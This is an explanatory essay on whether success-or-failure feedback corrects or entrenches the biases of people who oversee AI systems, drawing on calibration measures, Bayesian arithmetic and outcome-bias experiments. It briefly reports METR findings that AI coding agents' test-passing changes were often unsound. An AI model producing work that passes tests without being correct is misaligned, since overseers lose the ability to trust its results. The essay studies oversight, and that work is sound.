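# Does repeated outcome feedback correct or entrench the biases of people who oversee AI?

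## What an overseer learns from, and how bias is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people approve, reject, correct or rate what an AI system decides. Overseers include a programmer who reviews AI-written code before it goes live and a teacher who checks the marks that grading software proposes. Few overseers are ever told the correct answers. They usually get outcome feedback, which is news that a decision succeeded or failed, without an account of why. The programmer, for example, might learn that the new code ran for a month without trouble or that it crashed. It is an open question whether repeated outcome feedback improves an overseer's judgement, leaves it unchanged, or makes it worse while making the overseer more confident.

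Oversight runs in a loop. An AI system makes a decision, such as how to rewrite a function in a program, and the overseer approves or blocks it. The overseer later sees the outcome, often only for approved decisions, and treats it as evidence about both the AI and their own ability to spot its mistakes. They then judge the AI's next decision with slightly more trust or slightly more caution. Because each judgement depends on beliefs that earlier judgements helped to form, a mistaken belief can fade over time or reinforce itself.

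A decision is sound if it was right given what anyone could have known when it was made, however it turned out. If a coding program deletes a check on what users may type into a form, the change is unsound, even though the form will work perfectly until somebody types something odd. A careful, well-tested change can still fail because a supplier's server breaks down within the hour it goes live. Such outcomes are noisy, meaning that they depend partly on chance. People nevertheless tend to judge the same decision as better or worse because of a result that chance decided, a habit that psychologists call outcome bias.

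### A reviewer and a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI program that writes and edits software largely by itself. Reviewing the work of such agents is now an ordinary job: Anthropic, the company that makes the agent Claude Code, puts its users' average time with the tool at 20 hours a week. Take a reviewer who sees 100 changes a week from an agent. Of these, 70 are sound. Sound changes succeed 95% of the time and unsound ones 80% of the time. The figures are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. If every change went live, an average week would look like this:

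| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 66.5 | 3.5 | 70 |
| Unsound changes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| All changes | 90.5 | 9.5 | 100 |

The reviewer would see nine in ten changes succeed, although three in ten were unsound. About 24 unsound changes a week would be indistinguishable from sound ones by their outcomes.

Gaps of this sort turn up in real code, at least where "success" means passing automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews. Some rejections were about style and project conventions,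 which are less serious than unsoundness, but others were for changes that broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the proportion may well be different for current ones.

The allowance for inconsistency also matters, because even experts looking directly at the code find it hard to tell whether it is sound. METR mixed in human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

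### Calibration and discrimination

To find out whether an overseer is biased, a researcher needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case, established independently of the AI and the overseer. Bias here means error that leans in one direction, as opposed to random error. Suppose the reviewer states how likely each of the week's 100 changes is to be sound, and a panel of experts later works out which ones were.

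Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. Of the things a well-calibrated person judges 80% likely, 80% happen. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains for AI classifiers. The same arithmetic works for a person's stated probabilities. It sorts the judgements into groups of similar confidence, takes the distance in each group between average confidence and the share that was actually right, and averages those distances, giving larger groups more weight:

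calibration error = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |share sound − average confidence|

For the reviewer the sum might go as follows.

| Stated confidence | Changes | Actually sound | Share sound | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | | 11.5 points |

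The reviewer's calibration error is 11.5 percentage points. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so only the rows show the direction of the error. Here every gap reflects overconfidence in the agent. Pavlovic shows that the result can change with the number of groups, which is a problem when an overseer has made only a few dozen judgements.

A low calibration error does not make someone a good overseer. Pavlovic describes a program that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence, in a collection where seven pictures in ten are cats. Its calibration error is zero. If seven in ten changes were sound, a reviewer who said "70%" about every change would also have zero calibration error, but would not help decide which changes to block. Such a reviewer lacks discrimination, which is the ability to tell sound decisions from unsound ones, regardless of how confident the reviewer is overall.

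A reviewer can also have discrimination without calibration. Suppose a reviewer gives every sound change a 95% chance of being sound and every unsound one 85%. The calibration error is 29 points, nearly all of it from the unsound changes, but a rule of blocking everything below 90% would stop all 30 of them. When an overseer can only approve or block, discrimination determines how many unsound changes get through. Feedback could improve one of these abilities without changing the other.

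Forecasters often use a single figure that takes in both. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, with a sound change counted as 1 and an unsound one as 0, so lower is better. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* reviews a method from 1973 that splits the score into parts for uncertainty, calibration and discrimination. In its simplest form:

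Brier score = uncertainty + calibration − discrimination

Uncertainty reflects only how mixed the cases are (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here). Calibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table, about 0.015. Discrimination is the weighted average of the squared differences between each group's share of sound changes and the overall 70%, about 0.018. The reviewer scores 0.207. Someone who knew only the overall rate and said "70%" each time would score 0.210. The reviewer can tell sound changes from unsound ones to some extent, but overconfidence cancels most of the benefit.

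All of this goes wrong if success is used as a proxy for soundness. Since 90.5% of changes succeed, a reviewer who said "90%" about every change would look almost perfectly calibrated against the record of successes, but would be 20 points too confident against the ground truth.

### Persistence and entrenchment

One measurement of bias can't show whether feedback reduces it over time. Suppose the reviewer believes in the first week that 85 of the agent's 100 changes are sound, when 70 are. If a year of outcomes lowers the estimate to 73, feedback has corrected most of the bias. If the estimate is still about 85 and the reviewer is no surer of it, the bias shows persistence, meaning it stays about the same size despite feedback.

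Entrenchment is worse, and it can take two forms. The bias may grow, with the reviewer's estimate climbing to 92, or it may stay the same size while the reviewer becomes more confident in the estimate. A reviewer who began by thinking "85, but it could be anything from 60 to 95" and ends by thinking "85, give or take two" is as wrong as before and much harder to persuade. A study that recorded only the estimates would miss this increase in confidence.

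A researcher would also need a comparison group to show that feedback caused the change, because people get tired and agents get better or worse with each new version. The group would consist of similar overseers who did the same work but never learned the outcomes.

### Biases that come before any outcome

Overseers start out biased. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where the fair mark was 2. Any teacher could work out the fair mark from a list next to the exercise, which showed which of its five answers were correct. Each teacher then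 set their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points. With the harsh mark, the average gap was about 1.4 points under the human label and 1.6 under the AI label. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. With the lenient mark, the gaps were 1.9 under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, which was not a detectable difference. The AI label therefore had a modest effect, and only with the harsh mark. The marks were also far from fair under either label, even though the answers to the exercise had already been checked for the teachers. This finding has been noticed less, but it is at least as important for oversight.

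The reason for the AI effect is less certain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the study from one author's university, Megalokonomou explains that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The paper's statistical analysis also attributes most of the effect to perceived ability. But the teachers rated the grader only after setting their marks, and on average they rated human graders as more able than AI ones in the harsh version too. The Monash account also emphasizes the finding that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most, but the paper advises caution about this because some of the differences between groups are within the margin of error.

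Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to routine checking. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one, and counted accepting a wrong figure as undercorrection and rejecting a right one as overcorrection.

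How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but 31% of errors that broke a definition printed at the bottom of the screen. One table had a correct figure that took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. These are failures of discrimination, the ability to tell correct figures from wrong ones, and telling people to be more suspicious in general would not fix them.

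Other results concern participants' general tendency to accept or reject figures. Those who had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer than those who only had to click. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was similar (68%, against 66%). About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between these people may explain part of the pattern.

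Beck and colleagues also tested whether early experience shapes later judgement, by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have held beliefs too firm for three cases to shift, or may have judged each table afresh. Neither explanation is very informative about the effects of a long series of outcomes, because participants saw only ten tables and Beck and colleagues describe no step at which participants learned whether they had judged correctly. The teachers had one exercise and no feedback. In both experiments, the biases were those people already had when they arrived. The teachers also arrived with some familiarity with the technology, as nearly half used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons.

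### Two expectations

One might expect experience to correct such biases. Unsound changes fail more often than sound ones (20% versus 5% of the time in the coding example), so outcomes give some evidence of whether a change was sound. A reviewer who trusts the agent too much should see more failures than expected and become more cautious, and over enough weeks the luck in individual results should even out.

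Experience might instead entrench these biases. The same reviewer sees nine in ten changes succeed, week after week, and most of the unsound changes are among those that succeed. A reviewer who already trusts the agent can take each success as further proof, check less closely, and so notice fewer of the flaws that would have been reasons to trust it less.

Records of how people use coding agents are consistent with feedback either correcting or entrenching overseers' biases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic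 interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right. The agent was also improving, so some of the added trust was presumably earned. Its success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also counted only how often users stepped in, not how many unsound actions they let through.

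## How much a noisy success or failure can teach

In the coding example, a success is only weak evidence that a change was sound, because most unsound changes succeed too. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how weak. Suppose the reviewer starts by giving a change a 70% chance of being sound. After a success, the rule divides the share of changes that are sound and succeed by the share that succeed at all:

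chance sound after a success = (0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 73.5%

The same calculation after a failure gives:

chance sound after a failure = (0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.035 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 37%

A failure is much more informative than a success. Unsound changes fail four times as often as sound ones, while sound changes succeed only about 1.2 times as often as unsound ones. But there are only nine or ten failures a week, and a reviewer who took each one as proof that the change was unsound would be wrong 37% of the time.

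### How many outcomes it takes

A reviewer can also judge the agent as a whole by adding up outcomes. Suppose the reviewer believes that 70% of the agent's changes are sound, but a new version has lowered the figure to 50%. The success rate falls only from 90.5% to 87.5%. The reviewer has to notice three extra failures in every hundred changes, when chance typically moves the weekly count up or down by about three.

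To work out how many outcomes this takes, one has to fix two risks. Let the reviewer accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (deciding that the agent is worse than believed when it isn't) and ask for an 80% chance of noticing a real decline. If p is the success rate the reviewer expects and q the actual one, the number of outcomes needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (p − q)]²

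The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With p = 0.905 and q = 0.875, the sum in the numerator is 0.76. Dividing that by 0.03 and squaring the result gives roughly 640 outcomes. A reviewer who also wanted to notice an improvement would need about 810.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. Its last column assumes that experts establish whether each change was sound and are always right.

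| Share the reviewer believes is sound | True share | Outcomes needed | Expert-checked changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 640 | 35 |
| 85% | 70% | 900 | 42 |
| 70% | 65% | 9,700 | 530 |

Checking 35 changes for soundness gives as much information as observing 640 outcomes. Sound and unsound changes differ in success rate by only 15 points, so a 20-point difference in the share of sound changes produces a 3-point difference in success rate. The number of outcomes needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size.

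At 100 changes a week, 640 outcomes take a little over six weeks to collect. That is a best case, because it assumes that every change goes live, that the reviewer keeps an exact count and knows the 95% and 80% success rates, and that the agent stays the same throughout. The 5-point decline in the last row would take almost two years to detect, and few agents go that long without an update.

### Clean records

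Some failures are too rare to compare in this way. Suppose an agent has run 300 times without a disaster, such as deleting a customer database. If each run carried a 1% risk, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The clean record would therefore be surprising if the risk were above 1%, but it is compatible with any lower risk.

By the statistical rule of three, after n runs without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that the risk per run is below about 3/n. If the true risk were one in 1,000, an agent would have a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a disaster. At 100 runs a week, its users could still expect a disaster about every ten weeks. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or nearly six years at that rate. The rule applies only if the runs are independent and alike, so a clean record on easy tasks gives little reassurance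 about hard ones.

### Why noise alone does not entrench a bias

For these reasons, people learn slowly from noisy feedback, but on average it doesn't push a correct belief up or down. In the coding example, 90.5% of outcomes raise the reviewer's estimate for a change from 70% to 73.5%, and the other 9.5% lower it to 37%. The weighted average of the new estimates is still exactly 70%.

A mistaken belief gradually drifts towards the truth. Suppose the reviewer thinks that 85% of the agent's changes are sound when 70% are. For simplicity, suppose also that the reviewer considers only these two possibilities, with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of 85%. Each success multiplies those odds by about 1.025, because successes are slightly more common if 85% of changes are sound. Each failure divides them by 1.31. A week with the average mix of outcomes divides the odds by about 1.4. After six or seven such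 weeks the reviewer would find the two possibilities equally likely, and after 13 the odds would be about 9 to 1 in favour of 70%.

Bad luck could make a reviewer more confident in a false belief for a while. About one week in 13 would have five failures or fewer, and a week with exactly five would multiply the odds in favour of the mistaken belief by 2.7. But in the long run, lucky and unlucky weeks balance out, and the true success rate determines which way the odds move.

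Noise can't entrench a bias in the long run if the reviewer sees every outcome, or at least a fair sample of them, has the right model, and applies Bayes' rule properly. The model is right if the true share is among the possibilities considered and the assumed success rates of sound and unsound changes are correct. A bias that persists must have another cause, such as missing outcomes, a wrong assumption or a misreading of the results.

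Noise alone can make a bias persist. If a reviewer needs 900 outcomes to correct a bias but the agent changes after 500, the reviewer may never correct it.

### Learning from uncertain cues

Johnson and Halpin, writing about the design of information-processing systems, note that people consistently extract less information from data than Bayes' rule allows. Such caution would slow learning further without changing its direction. Experiments can test whether people do move in the right direction.

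Psychologists have studied how people learn from noisy outcomes since the 1950s, using a task called multiple-cue probability learning. Participants use several cues, such as the size of a circle and the position of a pointer on its edge, to predict a number. After each prediction, they learn the correct number. In most versions the cues only partly determine the number, so even the best predictions are often off. A code reviewer also has to combine uncertain signs of trouble. But these experiments differ from AI oversight because no AI took part and participants made their own predictions instead of judging somebody else's decisions. The correct number also tells participants more than they would learn from hearing only that a decision succeeded or failed.

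Holzworth's (1999) *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* summarises a 1965 experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers in which people learned well from outcome feedback. The 57 participants made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the outcome each time. The correlation between their predictions and the true values was about 0.73, and the highest possible was 0.83. They weighted the cues at about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21; the ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. After the first 40 trials, they reliably ranked the cues in the right order.

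The same researchers tested whether people could unlearn what outcomes had taught them. They gave 29 nurses a task in which the most useful cue and the worthless one switched roles after 100 trials. The nurses had ranked the original cues correctly within 20 trials, but after the switch they didn't get the new order right until the third block of 20. This is encouraging for anyone who oversees an agent that changes between versions, although the nurses were told the correct answer after every trial.

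In a 1973 experiment by Castellan, also in Holzworth's bibliography, 595 students made 400 predictions each, some with irrelevant cues on display. The irrelevant cues made predictions worse, and the effect shrank with experience but never disappeared.

### When outcomes get in the way

The best-known negative result is from Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973). They divided 30 students into groups that received the outcome after every trial, information about how the task worked, or both. According to Holzworth's summary, outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and impeded performance. An earlier experiment by Todd and Hammond, with 72 students, found a milder result. Participants who could compare their own use of each cue with its real value did better than those who saw only outcomes, and adding outcomes to that comparison didn't help further. Both experiments suggest that outcomes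 add little, or even distract, when people already have a good explanation of the task. They are weaker evidence about overseers, who usually have outcomes but no explanation.

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer took the pessimistic view further in a 1980 article called *In One Word: Not from Experience*. *The Effects of Feedback, Forecast, and Standard Error Information on Policy Decisions* (Callahan, 1990) cites it for the conclusion that learning from trial and error is slow and difficult, contrary to popular belief. Brehmer's earlier experiments suggest one reason, which is that people seem to begin with a ranked set of guesses about how a cue relates to the answer and try the most familiar first. "More of this means more of that" comes to mind more readily than "more of this means less of that", and participants learned the first faster. Outcomes help people choose among the guesses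 they already have, but may do little to help them form new ones.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgements. They used a standard equation that splits a person's accuracy into parts. Leaving out a usually small correction term, it is:

achievement = matching × predictability × consistency

Achievement is the correlation between a person's judgements and the true values. Matching measures whether the person weighs the cues as the task requires, and consistency measures how steadily they apply those weights. Predictability is the highest accuracy anyone could reach given the noise.

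Across the settings, predictability had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08), so people used the cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. This fits the argument that noise does not itself lead people to wrong beliefs, although the studies differed in many other ways that could hide an effect. In field studies, however, people were more consistent when the task was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52).

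Errors that are the same for every case don't change a correlation, so we can learn much more from these studies about how well people tell cases apart than about general overconfidence in an AI.

Karelaia and Hogarth also compared people's achievement before and after practice, which averaged 103 trials. Settings that combined several kinds of feedback appear in more than one row.

| Feedback | Settings | Achievement at the start | Average gain |
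|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| The person's own use of the cues | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| How the task works | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The groups started at different levels, and people who start low have more room to improve, so these results don't show that outcome feedback is worse than none. After adjusting for starting level and features of the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback helped. Information about the task did help, adding about 0.1 to the gain in matching times consistency, though they report no reliable effect on achievement itself. The no-feedback group had only ten settings, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from outcome feedback. They also cite earlier work in which outcome feedback helped in simple tasks, such as those with two cues.

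Most of this evidence concerns numerical predictions, but an overseer often faces a yes-or-no question. Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, point out that when the answer is a category, adding other feedback to the outcome had often failed to help or had even done harm. Their three experiments indicate that added feedback can help in these tasks too, if it helps people see which answer each cue favours.

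### Verdicts instead of answers

A small experiment suggests that a bare verdict, the feedback overseers usually get, can be much worse than a correct number. For a master's thesis, *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*, Rose (1974) asked 20 students to predict daily stock-market changes from the forecasts of three imaginary brokers, one much better than the others. Everyone made 40 predictions without feedback. For the next 40, one group saw the actual market change, and the other three saw only a grade for each prediction, on scales of two, three and five grades respectively.

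Achievement increased slightly in the group that saw the numbers, from 0.86 to 0.89. It fell from 0.89 to 0.83 among students who were told only "good" or "bad", and from 0.87 to 0.71 among those given one of five grades. According to Rose, these students still had a reasonable idea of how to use the forecasts, and their achievement fell mainly because they stopped applying it consistently.

Each group had only five students, and the grading was so harsh that even someone using the best possible strategy would have heard "bad" about half the time on the two-grade scale. That makes the experiment a poor test of verdicts in general, but it is close to the overseer's problem with noisy outcomes, where good judgement also gets bad results. Someone who changes a sound method after every bad result will never apply any method consistently. Connolly and Miklausich reported a similar effect in a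 1973 experiment, where adding errors to the feedback itself lowered performance mainly by making people less consistent, according to Holzworth's summary. In both cases noise made judgements more erratic, which is harmful but is not the same as entrenching a bias.

### What happens to confidence

People can also become more confident in an error, which is another form of entrenchment, so it matters whether feedback changes confidence as well as accuracy. Olsson and Juslin (1999), in *When Learning is Detrimental*, tested this with a simpler task that had no separate cues. Participants saw a line on a screen, judged whether it was longer or shorter than a Swedish 20-kronor note they could not see, and stated how sure they were. At first they were biased towards "longer", answering it 74% of the time although only half the lines were longer.

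Over 480 trials with feedback, the share of "longer" answers fell to 57%, and accuracy rose from 64% to 76%. The bias stayed low in a final round without feedback. Average confidence was 70% both before and after training, so participants went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The paper's title overstates the damage, since the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was about as large at the start. The experiment is a clear case of outcomes correcting a bias without correcting people's sense of how good they are, although the feedback was not noisy, since participants always learned the right answer.

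*A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) found that studying solved cases made people more confident but also more accurate. Fischhoff and Slovic had expected it to give people false confidence, because almost any result seems explicable in hindsight. In their first experiment, people spent five minutes studying ten samples of handwriting, half by Europeans and half by Americans, and then judged ten new ones. Those whose study samples were correctly labelled were more confident than the rest (75% against 65%), and they also got more right (77% against 53%). A task about diagnosing ulcers had a similar result.

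The researchers then tested a task they considered impossible to learn, predicting from price charts whether a stock would rise or fall over the next month. People who had seen how four other stocks turned out were right 49% of the time and 64% confident. People who had seen the same charts without the results were right 44% of the time and 67% confident. Both groups were overconfident, but seeing the results had not made the overconfidence worse. However, those who saw results saw only four, and they had not committed to a prediction beforehand, unlike an overseer, who commits to one by approving a change.

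## Judging a decision by how it turned out

A reviewer can reasonably think less of a change after it fails, because the failure is some evidence that the change was unsound. Outcome bias occurs when the reviewer's opinion shifts more than that evidence justifies. To isolate the bias, experimenters tell people everything relevant to a decision and vary only the outcome.

### One decision, two endings

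*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people judge a decision by how it turned out, in five experiments with students. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the man recovers in one version and dies in the other. Twenty students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

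Across seven such pairs of medical cases, the average gap in ratings was 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs. When the ratings differed, the successful version got the higher one almost five times as often as the unsuccessful version.

An experiment with 20 people can't give a precise estimate. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The researchers registered their main predictions and analyses in advance, which prevents them from picking the analysis with the best result. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary between people). When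 the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

These effects are large, and seeing only one ending is also closer to an overseer's position. But Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario. They also told every group an outcome, so their results don't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

Participants may have imagined that the physician knew something more. In Baron and Hershey's third experiment, 40 students therefore rated choices between gambles, knowing that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a cautious choice about 5 points higher, on average, when they learned that the rejected gamble would have paid less.

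The fifth experiment came closest to measuring reliance. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate chose twice, using each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. The students then said whether they would let the classmate choose again.

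After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 less. The other 67 did not change. In half the versions, the classmate started with the unknown deck and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the deck was poor, but not after a red one. So in these versions the losing classmate had decided better than the winning one, but students still shifted their trust towards the winner.

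### What people think they are doing

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven showed the bias anyway, including some who said that outcomes had not influenced them. In the fourth experiment, 29 students rated physicians' decisions and predicted the physicians' future competence. The instructions said that the physicians did not perform the operations themselves and knew nothing more than the students did. Even without the ratings of students who thought outcomes should count, a good result added about 3 points on each scale, one of 60 points and the other of 100. These effects are much smaller than those in the gambles, but they include an effect on predictions about decisions not yet made.

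The online participants were less likely to agree that outcomes are irrelevant. When asked whether one should take the outcome into account, they averaged about 4.3 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the ratings they had just given. Only 44 said outcomes should probably or definitely not count, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. An instruction to ignore outcomes would therefore face two obstacles, since most people don't accept the principle and those who do fail to follow it.

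Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. People may apply a useful rule, that bad results come from bad decisions, in cases where it doesn't hold. A death also draws attention to the risks of operating, although the students' ratings of the arguments supported this explanation only in some cases. Some students seemed to regard luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". In the experiments in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026), people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known result as having been predictable, can also distort judgments of decisions, but Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to prevent this.

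The evidence is weaker for moral judgements. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that people judged the ethics of a decision differently depending on chance results, especially when the victim was identified. Li, Moore and colleagues, whose team included Bazerman, did not confirm this finding in the main preregistered analysis of their 2025 paper, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*. Findings about how people judge the competence of a decision may not apply to how they judge whether an AI system behaved ethically.

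### Scepticism that finds nothing

Supervising auditors resembles overseeing AI. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 audit seniors from two large accounting firms to evaluate a fictional junior auditor named Sam. Sam had noticed that a division's revenue rose by 7% while its workforce and production space each shrank by about a fifth, and went over budget investigating this. Some seniors read that Sam found a significant misstatement in the accounts, and others read that the accounts were correct.

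Sam scored 3.26 for finding a misstatement and 1.65 for finding none, on a scale from −5 to 5 where 0 meant "met expectations". A 2016 experiment with 96 seniors had produced almost the same scores, 3.18 and 1.69. Brazel and colleagues call the lower score a penalty, but it is still above expectations, so Sam received a smaller reward for the same justified suspicion.

They also tried to remove the effect by giving half of the 89 seniors a note in the budget file that explained why the mismatch had called for more tests. When Sam found nothing, the average rating was 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without it. About a fifth of the seniors later misreported whether they had seen a detailed explanation, but excluding them did not change the conclusion. In the 2016 experiment, neither consultation between Sam and the supervisor nor strong support from the client's audit committee had removed the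 effect.

An overseer's checks can also be judged by how they turn out. In the coding example, 70% of changes are sound, so even a reviewer who never made a mistake would find nothing wrong in seven checks out of ten. A manager who judged each check by what it found would think most of them were a waste of time, and the reviewer might too. Brazel and colleagues ask whether junior auditors who are repeatedly marked down for checks that find nothing stop looking for inconsistencies, but they leave the question to future research.

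### Lucky goals and narrow defeats

Professional sport allows this bias to be tested outside the laboratory, where the judges are experts and the stakes are high. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football (soccer) shots that hit the frame of the goal. According to their article for The Conversation, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched scoring shots with non-scoring ones taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. Although the players had performed equally well, the scorers received much higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match.

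The effect was stronger for up-and-coming players than for established ones, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked. A judge who mistakes luck for evidence will be swayed more by it when there is little other evidence. If the same holds for AI, luck would most affect judgments of newly released systems.

Automated scores can have the same problem. *Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026), a study mainly about racial bias, analysed player ratings that a computer program calculates from match statistics. Narrowly scoring instead of narrowly missing raised a player's rating by 0.57 standard deviations. A rating meant to record contributions to the result may reasonably count goals, but it is then a poor guide to how well somebody played.

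Coaches also judge their own decisions by results, as an overseer does after approving a change. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, examined 5,661 American football games over 25 seasons, measuring how often each team passed the ball instead of running with it. Teams stuck to their previous mix of passing and running more than twice as strongly after a win as after a loss. Much of that could be sensible learning, but a difference remained between narrow wins and narrow losses, which provide almost the same evidence about a strategy. Coaches also changed their attacking strategy when the defence was to blame.

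The 2015 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* found the same pattern in professional basketball, even after expected losses. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price and a co-writer report that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Coaches also responded slightly to how many free throws the other team made, which they can't control. According to a release from BYU, the researchers' university, hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season.

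Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023) confirmed the basketball result in *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?* and extended it to women's and college teams. They also found that the bias had weakened over time in some cases.

### When an outcome is real evidence

The main objection to this is that outcomes can reveal things the evaluator did not know. Baron and Hershey accept that when evaluators can't see what a decision maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable sign that the decision maker missed or ignored something. Lefgren and colleagues give the example of a home buyer who finds a serious mould problem soon after the purchase and suspects that the seller knew. When similar decisions recur, their outcomes also reveal the odds, just as repeated draws from an unknown deck reveal its mix of colours.

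Judging a decision partly by its result is not a bias when the result could supply information the evaluator lacks, and overseers of AI often lack such information. A coding agent may have read files that the reviewer never opened, and a failure may be the first sign that the agent overlooked something in them. How far the reviewer's opinion should fall depends on how much the reviewer already knew. Someone who gave a change a 70% chance of being sound should drop to 37% after a failure, while someone who had examined it thoroughly and was 99% sure should drop only to 96%.

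The objection fails when the outcome reveals nothing new about the decision. If everyone knows the odds of a roulette bet, the result doesn't show whether the bet was wise. If a coach already knows that the team finished one point behind, the fact that this counts as a loss adds no information about the strategy. The participants in the medical experiments may not have believed that they had all the relevant facts, but Baron and Hershey reply that doubting this without a good reason would still bias their judgement.

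The audit experiments are less clear. The seniors rated Sam's overall performance instead of the decision to investigate, and uncovering a misstatement may take skill as well as luck, so part of the difference in ratings may be fair.

### From one judgement to many

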